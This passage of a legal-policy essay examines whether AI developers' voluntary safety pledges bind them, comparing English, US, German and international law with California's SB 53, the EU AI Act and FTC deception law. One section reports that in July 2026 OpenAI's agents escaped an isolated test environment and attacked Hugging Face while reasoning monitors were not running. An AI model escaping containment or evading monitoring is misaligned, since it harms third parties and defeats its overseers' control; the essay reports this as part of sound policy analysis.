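In the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Davies and another) v The Commissioners* (2011), the claimants argued that the tax authority was bound by its own regular practice. Two claimants who had left Britain to work for a Belgian company, and a third, Mr Gaines-Cooper, said they were no longer UK residents. They argued that officials had for years interpreted the authority's booklet on residence in a way that was more generous than the ordinary law, so that someone who went abroad and kept his return visits below a certain number of days escaped British tax.

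The authority accepted that it had to follow its own booklet, even where the booklet was more generous than the law. But the court found, by four votes to one, that the booklet did not mean what the claimants said it meant, and that they had not proved a settled practice of departing from it. They needed to show a practice "so unambiguous, so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it amounted to a specific commitment, and they did not have enough evidence.

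Three tests would not easily meet that standard. Each may be unambiguous, but three examples leave open what the practice is. It might be to test every model, only models much stronger than the last, or only models released while a particular grant lasts. The fourth release could be the first that some of these descriptions cover and others do not.

A practice that does not create a legitimate expectation can still limit how a public body ends it. For more than twenty years the Inland Revenue used its discretion to accept late applications from Unilever, and then it refused one without warning. The Court of Appeal held in *Regina v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Unilever plc* (1996) that the practice did not create a legitimate expectation, but that changing it without warning was so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The Revenue could presumably have ended the practice lawfully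 by sending Unilever a letter saying that it would enforce the deadline from the next year.

### When an authority has made a promise

English courts have occasionally gone further and required a public body to provide the benefit itself. Ms Coughlan, very severely disabled by a road accident, lived in a hospital that the health authority wanted to close. The authority moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House and assured them that it would be their home for life, but later decided to close Mardon House too. According to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the Court of Appeal held in 1999 that the promise had created a legitimate expectation and that the authority had not shown an overriding public interest.

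Later judges have put weight on how few people the promise covered. The cost of keeping a promise to eight patients is known, and each patient can say what the promise meant to her. The larger and more political the subject, the more freedom judges leave to the government. According to *Stuck at a Crossroad*, a critique in the Cambridge Law Journal, the boundaries between the kinds of expectation recognized in *Coughlan* are malleable at best, so it is hard to predict which promises a court will enforce.

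Geraldine Finucane's case, decided in 2019, is a better comparison for a public safety pledge. Gunmen murdered her husband, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989. In 2004 the government promised a public inquiry into his death, but a later government ordered a cheaper review by a single lawyer instead. The UK Supreme Court agreed that ministers had made a clear and unequivocal promise, but rejected this part of her appeal. Lord Kerr reasoned that a legitimate expectation is difficult to enforce when a government changes its mind in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. He also described the promise as procedural and made to the world at large, not just to her.

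In the same judgment Lord Kerr said that he would not have required her to show that she lost anything by relying on the promise. He reasoned that good administration is incompatible with letting public authorities go back on their undertakings "at whim" whenever the people they promised cannot prove a loss, though he did not have to decide the point. If he was right, English public law gives more protection than promissory estoppel to people like Scanlon's man with a secret, who want a promise kept but have not arranged anything around it. So a public body in variant B could drop the test, but it would owe the public a genuine reason for doing so.

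These public-law rules do not apply directly to a private company. Lord Diplock said in the GCHQ case that courts can review a decision only if the decision-maker's powers come from public law, and not merely from an agreement between private parties. The Court of Appeal later extended review to the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body that oversaw company takeovers in London without any statutory powers, because it was doing a regulator's job. An outside testing body might come within that decision if governments treated its approval as a licence to release. But a developer that arranges tests of its own product does not regulate anyone, so it is not held to the standard of good administration that applies to people with public power.

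### Reliance on an American agency's policy

Federal agencies in the United States may also end policies they were free to adopt, but they must consider the people who relied on those policies. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on this is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department created a programme, DACA, that let people brought to the country illegally as children apply for two years' protection from deportation, with permission to work, and later apply to renew it. About 700,000 people held this protection when the department decided in 2017 to wind the programme down, after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful.

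In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020), all parties agreed that the department could end DACA. The Supreme Court still set aside the department's decision to end it, by five votes to four, because the department had not considered some obvious questions. These included whether to keep the protection from deportation but drop the benefits that came with it, and what would happen to people who had enrolled in degrees, started careers or bought homes expecting that they could stay.

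The department answered that nobody could have relied on DACA, since the original memorandum stated that it conferred no substantive rights and the protection lasted only two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that these features might reduce the weight of the reliance, but said the department still had to consider it. After doing so, the department could have concluded that other interests mattered more, or allowed a longer wind-down for people in the middle of a degree or a course of medical treatment. The Court also refused to consider the fuller reasons that a new Secretary gave nine months later. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that reliance on an unlawful programme was irrelevant.

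The Court's approach is useful for thinking about variant C. Under it, a reserved right to revise a policy affects how much weight a person's reliance deserves, but doesn't reduce it to zero. If a developer skipped a test in March, reasons it published in June would not answer a complaint about the skipped test. If people judge each revision on its merits, as Karnofsky wanted, that judgment would include the losses of those who relied on the old policy.

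However, the rule legally binds only agencies. Congress gives them power on the condition that they do not use it arbitrarily, and courts enforce that condition. A private company may act arbitrarily in most matters. The signatories at Seoul came closest to accepting a similar condition when they agreed to explain changes of approach publicly, but they did not agree to consider anyone's reliance before making them.

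### The third Christmas bonus

The German rule of *betriebliche Übung*, or established workplace practice, goes further than either of these because it can require the employer to keep paying. If an employer repeats a benefit so regularly that employees can reasonably conclude they will receive it permanently, the benefit becomes part of their contracts. For an annual bonus paid to the whole workforce, the Federal Labour Court has long treated three payments without reservation as enough. Other benefits may need more or fewer repetitions, depending on their size and frequency.

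The court explains this as a contract. The employer makes an offer by paying repeatedly, and the employees accept it without having to say anything. What matters is how a reasonable employee would have understood the payments, not whether the employer meant to bind itself, so this rule is also consistent with Atiyah's view and not with Owens's. Some German scholars find the contract rather fictional and have preferred to say that the law protects the employees' trust.

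An employee can't reach that understanding if the payments have another explanation. If an employer pays because it wrongly believes that a collective agreement requires it to, it has not offered anything, so the payments don't create a practice. Similarly, if a developer ran three tests because it thought a law required them, the tests would be little evidence of what it would do voluntarily.

Varying amounts are a harder case. The court once held that employees who received a different sum each year could conclude only that the employer would make a new decision each time. In 2015, however, it allowed a claim by a single employee who had received year-end payments of varying size for three years. He could expect a payment every year, and the employer had to set the amount fairly. If a court ever applied this reasoning to tests, a developer whose tests changed from one model to the next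 could not rely on the changes alone to show that it had no settled practice.

An employer cannot easily end a practice once it exists. The employer may exclude new recruits, but for existing staff it has to agree a change with each of them or dismiss them with an offer of new terms, and German law restricts both the dismissal and the terms. For some years, the court also let an employer end a bonus entitlement by paying the bonus three more times while describing it as voluntary, provided nobody objected. The court abandoned this rule in 2009 because German law on standard contract terms generally doesn't let a business treat a customer's or employee's silence as consent.

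### What a reservation has to look like

Employers responded by trying to prevent the practice from arising. The simplest method is a note with each payment, stating that the payment is voluntary and gives no right to one in future years. This usually works, because an employee who reads the note every December can't reasonably conclude that the bonus is permanent.

It was tempting to put the note in the employment contract once and forget about it. The Federal Labour Court has cut back such clauses in several decisions:

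- In 2008 it refused to let an employer promise a bonus in one sentence of a standard contract and call it voluntary in another, because the two sentences contradict each other.
- In 2011 it struck down a clause that covered every future benefit of whatever kind, because such a clause could also defeat promises that the employer made later.
- In 2023 it rejected a clause that did not make clear that individual agreements would still count.

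The court also does not let an employer declare that regular pay for work is voluntary, because the employee has earned it.

Companies that write safety frameworks reserve the right to revise them, but they usually state this only once and in general terms. The developer in variant A would better meet the German standard by writing in each test report, "We chose to run this test and may not run one for our next model." Nobody who had read that in three reports could claim they were entitled to expect a fourth test. The developer would lose only the credit that came from letting people think the tests would continue.

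The German rule doesn't cover safety tests. It makes a benefit to employees part of a contract they already have, and an outside test of a model isn't that sort of benefit, even for staff who care about it. A member of the public has no contract with the developer to which a fourth test could be added. Employees also give their work in exchange for the bonus and often count on it to pay for Christmas or heating. The courts review employers' reservations strictly because employees are poorly placed to negotiate a standard contract.

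### One-sided declarations by states

A regular practice among states becomes customary law only if they follow it because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice noted in 1969 that states follow many rules of ceremony almost without exception, but do so from courtesy, convenience or tradition. The developer in variant A could easily show that it never believed the law required its practice.

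A public declaration can bind a state under international law. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and several ministers announced that that summer's planned tests would be the last in the atmosphere and that later ones would be underground. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself and that there was nothing left to decide. It reasoned that a state is bound by a public declaration if it intends to be, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts or replies. The court based this on good faith, since states could hardly cooperate without trusting each other's declarations.

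A rule that doesn't require acceptance would avoid Darwall's and Owens's difficulty with pledges to the public. But the court had to find that France intended to be bound, and critics have doubted whether France had that intention. France had refused to take part in the proceedings, and none of its officials had said they were taking on a legal obligation.

The court has been more cautious since. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's ruling on its border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through his own capital. In 1986 a chamber of the court held that this statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. France, by contrast, had addressed the whole world and had no other practical way to bind itself. A developer dealing with a government office is in Mali's position,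 because the two could sign a contract. If neither proposed one, that is some evidence that the developer did not mean to be legally bound.

A binding declaration also applies only to the conduct it specifies. When France announced new underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its earlier case against France. The court refused by twelve votes to three because France's undertaking had covered only atmospheric tests.

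In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out ten principles on such declarations. A declaration must be public, clear and specific, and doubts about its scope count in favour of a narrow reading. Once it binds, the state may not revoke it "arbitrarily". Three things help to decide whether a revocation is arbitrary:

1. what the declaration itself provides about revocation
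2. how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it
3. how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

This test would suit voluntary safety commitments fairly well. In variant C, the reserved right to revise would count for the developer under the first heading. In variant D, the closed programme would count against the developer under the second, if it had made a declaration at all. Competition would usually be a weak excuse under the third, because in treaty law a change of circumstances must be one the parties did not foresee.

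The principles apply only to states, though, and the reason for them is weaker for companies. No legislature has authority over both France and Australia, so the two states depend on each other's word more than the people affected by a company depend on the company's. If a government doubts that a developer will keep its commitment, it can pass a law requiring the same conduct.

### Whether the reasons reach a developer

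| Rule | What binds | How to stop | Reason for the rule, and its fit with a private developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English legitimate expectation | A clear promise, or a practice settled enough to amount to one | Usually reasons, notice or consultation; after a specific promise, an overriding public interest | Fair use of public power; poor fit |
| US agency law after *Regents* | A duty to weigh reliance, not a duty to keep the policy | A reasoned decision that considers reliance at the time | Limits on delegated power; poor fit, but a good model for revising a policy |
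| German workplace practice | Repeated benefits without reservation, classically for three years | Agreement, or dismissal with an offer of new terms; a note with each payment prevents the duty | Employees' dependence and their existing contract; partial fit |
| Declarations by states | A clear public statement made with intent to be bound | Any revocation that is not arbitrary | Trust where no legislature exists; partial fit across borders |

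*Asmus*, the California case about ending an open-ended job-security policy, allowed an exit similar to those in the first two rows. Dependence is the reason that comes closest to fitting a developer. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in, just as an employee can't award herself a bonus. An outside body that has built up a team for these tests may also depend on the developer for work. It could reasonably ask for a contract that sets a notice period. For everyone else, dependence is a better argument for a law that guarantees access to every dangerous model than for a rule that binds only developers who have already allowed access three times. Such a rule would give a cautious company a reason to stop after the second test.

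## Statutes and regulators that hold developers to their published words

Legislators can avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, whatever it contains. California did so in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Older laws against misleading consumers cover some of the same promises, because a company that says it tests every model but doesn't has misled anyone who believed it. Under both kinds of law, the developer largely chooses its own words and may later change them, so its obligations depend heavily on how and when it makes those changes.

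### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards that total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

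A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside assessors. It need only cover catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

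The Act doesn't set the danger thresholds or require outside testing. A developer could apparently satisfy the provision on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it thinks this would be useful. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore required developers to have a framework and follow it, but left most of the content to them.

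The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, although the Act excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

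The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments to the bill cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a legislative analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version that would have required outside auditors to check each developer every year, from 2030, against its own safety protocols. The enacted text does not require audits. The state therefore depends heavily on what developers publish and what their employees report. The Act protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation.

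### The fourth release under the California Act

Suppose the developer in variant B is large enough for the Act to apply, and its framework includes its statement that an outside body will test every release. If it then releases the fourth model untested, it has violated the framework and is liable to a penalty. Nobody has to show that the statement was a promise, that they relied on it, or that the missing test caused harm, each of which would have been a serious obstacle in court.

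But the developer can also remove the sentence, even though it never reserved a right to revise its policy. The Act provides for changes to frameworks and requires only that the developer publish and justify them. Variants B and C therefore have almost the same result. In both, the developer may drop the outside test if it amends the framework first. Skipping the test in March and amending the policy in June would be a violation either way, because the old framework still applied in March.

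The 30-day period leaves a smaller gap. The developer could amend its framework internally on 1 March, release the untested model on 5 March and publish the amendment on 31 March. It could then argue that it complied with the framework in force at release and published the change on time. The Attorney General could answer that the Act requires compliance with a published framework, and that the one published as of 5 March still provided for outside testing of every model. The Attorney General's reading fits the Act's purpose better, and leaving the old text on the website for those weeks would also look like a misleading statement about compliance.

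The Act thus requires a developer that drops a commitment only to give its reasons, which it can do afterwards. The developer need not warn anyone beforehand, consider who relied on the old text or compensate them for their losses. The Act sets no standard for the reasons, so "Our competitors don't do this" would seem to be enough, although a false reason would be a separate violation.

The developer must keep a framework that addresses all ten subjects for as long as the Act covers the developer. The Act therefore imposes a duty to continue having a framework, but it doesn't require the developer to continue any particular test.

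In variant A, the developer never wrote anything about future outside tests, so it may have no published statement to violate. It must still disclose with the fourth model how far outside evaluators were involved. If they were not involved at all, the DNA company that relaxes its screening whenever a new model appears will be warned if it reads the report. The office in variant D gets the same information only on the day of release, which is too late for it.

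### A dispute about what a framework meant

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour by such models. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

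OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and uses stand-in tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

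The Act has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but none for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its own policy, that might lower the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation, but it wouldn't clearly prevent one. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which is some reason not to let OpenAI choose the meaning of its own unclear sentence after the release. But if the sentence did mean what OpenAI says, OpenAI followed it, and the public safety report merely explained an existing rule.

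The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, still said only that some people had claimed a violation. No official finding appears to have followed.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework provides for working with third parties on evaluations, while the new document says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If the new document is the one SB 53 enforces, OpenAI could skip an outside test without violating the framework. The Preparedness Framework would still matter legally, because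 a developer may not mislead people in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk, but abandoning a practice described there would no longer be a violation in itself.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". That is a fair summary of the duty, and a company can make it easier to meet by publishing a cautious document to be judged by, separate from the demanding one it uses to reassure people.

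### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The main differences are that the New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and has a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that openly changed its policy would be in much the same position in New York as in California.

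The most obvious weakness of this approach is the lack of outside checking, because a state can't easily penalize a company for departing from its framework if only the company knows what it did. The first thing to compare in other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, is therefore who verifies the developer's account of its own conduct.

Under European law, the duties exist whether or not a developer publishes anything. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. Signing is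 voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

A signatory can withdraw from the code without breaking the law, but it is still obliged to test its models. It loses the accepted way of showing that it complies and must satisfy the European Commission by other means. The Commission has said that it expects developers outside the code to explain how their own measures compare with it, and that they may receive more requests for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the underlying duties, and it may take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

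The code is also the only one of these texts that comes close to requiring the fourth outside test. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine each model, with two main exceptions. One applies if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already gone through the process. The other applies if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. A developer could not use the first exception merely to save two weeks, but it might if its fourth model was a smaller version of its third.

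| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Code signatories must follow it and give it to the regulator; a public summary where needed |
| Outside testing | Must describe the approach and disclose what was done | Much as in California | Code signatories must arrange it, with exceptions |
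| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws also bear on the White House commitments, which the signatories intended to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". A company might argue that SB 53 has now ended its commitments, but that would replace a commitment to external red-teaming with a duty to describe its approach to external red-teaming. The argument is stronger in Europe, where the law requires testing, although a developer there can meet its legal duties without signing the code.

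### When a broken pledge becomes a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It predates AI by decades and doesn't require a company to have published a framework. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

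The law firm Kelley Drye argued in 2023 that the FTC's power to act against false claims covers the White House commitments. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely said they complied with voluntary schemes, including Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes. Joining these schemes was voluntary, but a company could not say it followed one when it didn't. The firm admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

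The FTC judges a claim by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer. In variant C, a home page claim that independent experts test every model could therefore outweigh a reservation deep in a technical document. The reservation wouldn't necessarily protect a developer that skipped the test while the claim was still posted.

If the developer first took the claim down and told customers that the fourth model had no outside test, it would mislead nobody from then on, and section 5 would have little bearing on whether it should have tested the model. Like the duties that Owens attaches to informing people, deception law requires the developer to keep its statements true, which it can do by changing either its conduct or the statements.

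### Changing a promise after people have acted on it

A company cannot always fix a broken promise by updating its policy, as the Gateway Learning case of 2004 shows. Gateway, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, said in its privacy policy that it would not sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information out, including the ages and sexes of customers' children, and a couple of months later it revised the policy to permit this.

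The FTC made three allegations against Gateway. First, Gateway rented out customers' information while its old policy was still in force, which made that policy false. Second, Gateway had said it would tell customers about material changes, but it only posted the new text. The third allegation matters most for a right to revise. The FTC alleged that it was unfair for Gateway to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one, even though the published policy was accurate by then.

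Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply such changes to information it already held unless customers actively consented. It remained free to adopt a different policy for information it collected later. No court ruled on the FTC's theory, but the FTC has repeated its position since.

A comparable safety complaint requires a customer who has already given something up. A hospital that pays in January for a year's service because the developer tests every release is in a similar position to Gateway's customers. If the developer moves the hospital to an untested new model in June, having announced in May that it would no longer test every release, the announcement doesn't return the hospital's money. Offering to keep the hospital on the tested model or refund the rest of the year would probably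 resolve the complaint. Someone who first subscribes in July, after reading the new policy, has no such complaint.

Materiality is harder to prove for a promise to test for biological-weapons risk than it was for a promise about children's data. Parents might well have bought a different reading course if they had known the promise would be broken. But a person who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care whether an outside body tested its answers about pathogens, even though she would care about an attack. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, and a business customer worried about its own liability might choose a supplier because of such testing. Still, deception law protects the people who choose the product, and the victims of an attack may never have been customers.

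The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, but it can obtain an order, and a company that breaks the order faces civil penalties. An order that required outside testing, or banned unproven claims about testing, would turn a voluntary pledge into a legal obligation while it was in force.

### The investigations and suits of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 didn't cover the attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but this one involved stolen credentials. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California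 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

The FTC's older powers are broader. On 30 September a senior official confirmed an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The day before, at the White House, technology executives had signed voluntary safety principles that President Trump called "morally" binding. If a signatory falsely advertised that it followed those principles, the FTC could treat the advertisement like a false claim to follow Privacy Shield.

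The FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry and includes METR, the evaluation group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reported that on 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did, but it has not said so. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company.

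California went further when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors which read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This helps the state much more if OpenAI told the public that such monitoring was always on than if it said only that monitoring was important.

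Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. Florida had already sued the company in June, alleging that it concealed ChatGPT's dangers from customers. These suits all allege that OpenAI's statements were misleading when it made them, so none depends on the company having stopped a safety practice.

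### A commitment that one party cannot end

OpenAI has also made a different kind of safety commitment, in an agreement with a state regulator. It began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn the business that the nonprofit controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California's Attorney General, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. On 27 October 2025 he and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which he agreed not to object and OpenAI made commitments about how it would run the new structure.

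In its memorandum with the Attorney General, OpenAI made two commitments that are expressly about continuing existing safety measures. It agreed that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It also agreed that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The parties accepted that a San Francisco court would resolve disputes, that the Attorney General was relying on OpenAI's statements, and that neither side could end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

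OpenAI's commitments to California avoid most of the difficulties with public pledges. An identifiable official accepted them on behalf of the people of California and gave something in return, so enforcing them does not require promissory estoppel. He can go to court if OpenAI breaks the commitments and release OpenAI if they become pointless. OpenAI has no right to amend the text by publishing a justification, which it could do with a framework under SB 53.

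The commitments are less strict than their form suggests. OpenAI promised to continue "measures" for teenagers without specifying which ones, so it could presumably replace any of them as long as it kept doing something that reduced the risk. The committee must keep its power to halt a release but never has to use it. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General advance notice of material changes to that power, which implies that OpenAI expects to be able to make some. The memorandum doesn't require outside testing, so the developer in the invented example could have signed the same text and still canceled its fourth test, unless the committee insisted on it.

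The committee seems to have used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted that by September 2026 OpenAI hadn't yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the memorandum requires within a year of the restructuring. A deadline like that is much easier to enforce than a promise to continue taking measures.

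Few other developers are likely to sign a similar agreement. The Attorney General had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI's business belonged to a charity and the company needed him not to object. To get the same from an ordinary company, a state would have to pass a law or offer something in return, such as a public contract. A later official could also consent to ending the agreement, as with the White House pledges.

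## The record of kept, weakened and dropped commitments

OpenAI needs California's consent to end the commitments in its memorandum. Developers can end most other safety commitments at any time without anyone's consent. Since 2023, they have kept some, quietly reinterpreted others, and replaced a few with weaker ones. Two groups have tried to score the whole industry's record, and several cases are documented well enough to examine individually.

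### Two scorecards

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, one indicator is external red-teaming, and another is whether the red-teaming covered all the listed risks. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. They traced much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

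The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged about 45 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure fits the other results. Three companies earned two of the three available points and none earned all three, which leaves one point each for the remaining two and a total of 8 points out of 48, or about 17 percent. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to red-teaming for every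 listed kind of risk, so on the published evidence the other companies kept that commitment only partly at best.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe exactly how they protect their model weights. Some points were also very easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or images to watermark.

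The larger limitation for the question of a duty to continue is that Wang and colleagues scored each company at a single date. A company that invited outside testers for its 2024 flagship model keeps the point even if it never invites them again. The scores also don't separate companies that changed their practices after signing from companies that would have done the same work anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested, partly to clear this up, that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they had done about each commitment.

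The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is better for finding reversals because the institute repeats it about every six months. For the summer edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the four had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The institute also found that all four had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

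These are also the four companies with the highest overall grades. Mistral, which came last, and DeepSeek, which also failed, had published no safety framework, so they had no framework pledges to weaken. A ranking based only on dropped commitments would therefore put Mistral above Anthropic. The institute avoided this by grading what each company does now as well as how it has changed.

The institute campaigns on AI risk and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Some of its reviewers are campaigners too, including Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode. Encode's general counsel sided with the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. A panel like this will probably take a weakened pause pledge more seriously than most people would. But anyone can check the finding against the companies' own documents, and those of OpenAI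 and Anthropic support it. A more serious problem is that "weakened or voided" covers both an exception a company has written down but not used and a pledge it has withdrawn.

Neither group measured reliance. To find a real case of variant D, someone would have to ask governments, customers and employees what they did, or decided not to do, because a developer had made a commitment. The individual cases contain only a little evidence about this.

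### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Compute is the processing capacity that AI research depends on. OpenAI gave a figure and a period and reserved no right to change its mind, so this is a clear example of variant B.

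The pledge was smaller than it sounds because "to date" fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, with invented figures, that this was 100 units and that the total reached 1,000 by 2027. OpenAI would owe the team 20 units over the four years, or 2 percent of the later total.

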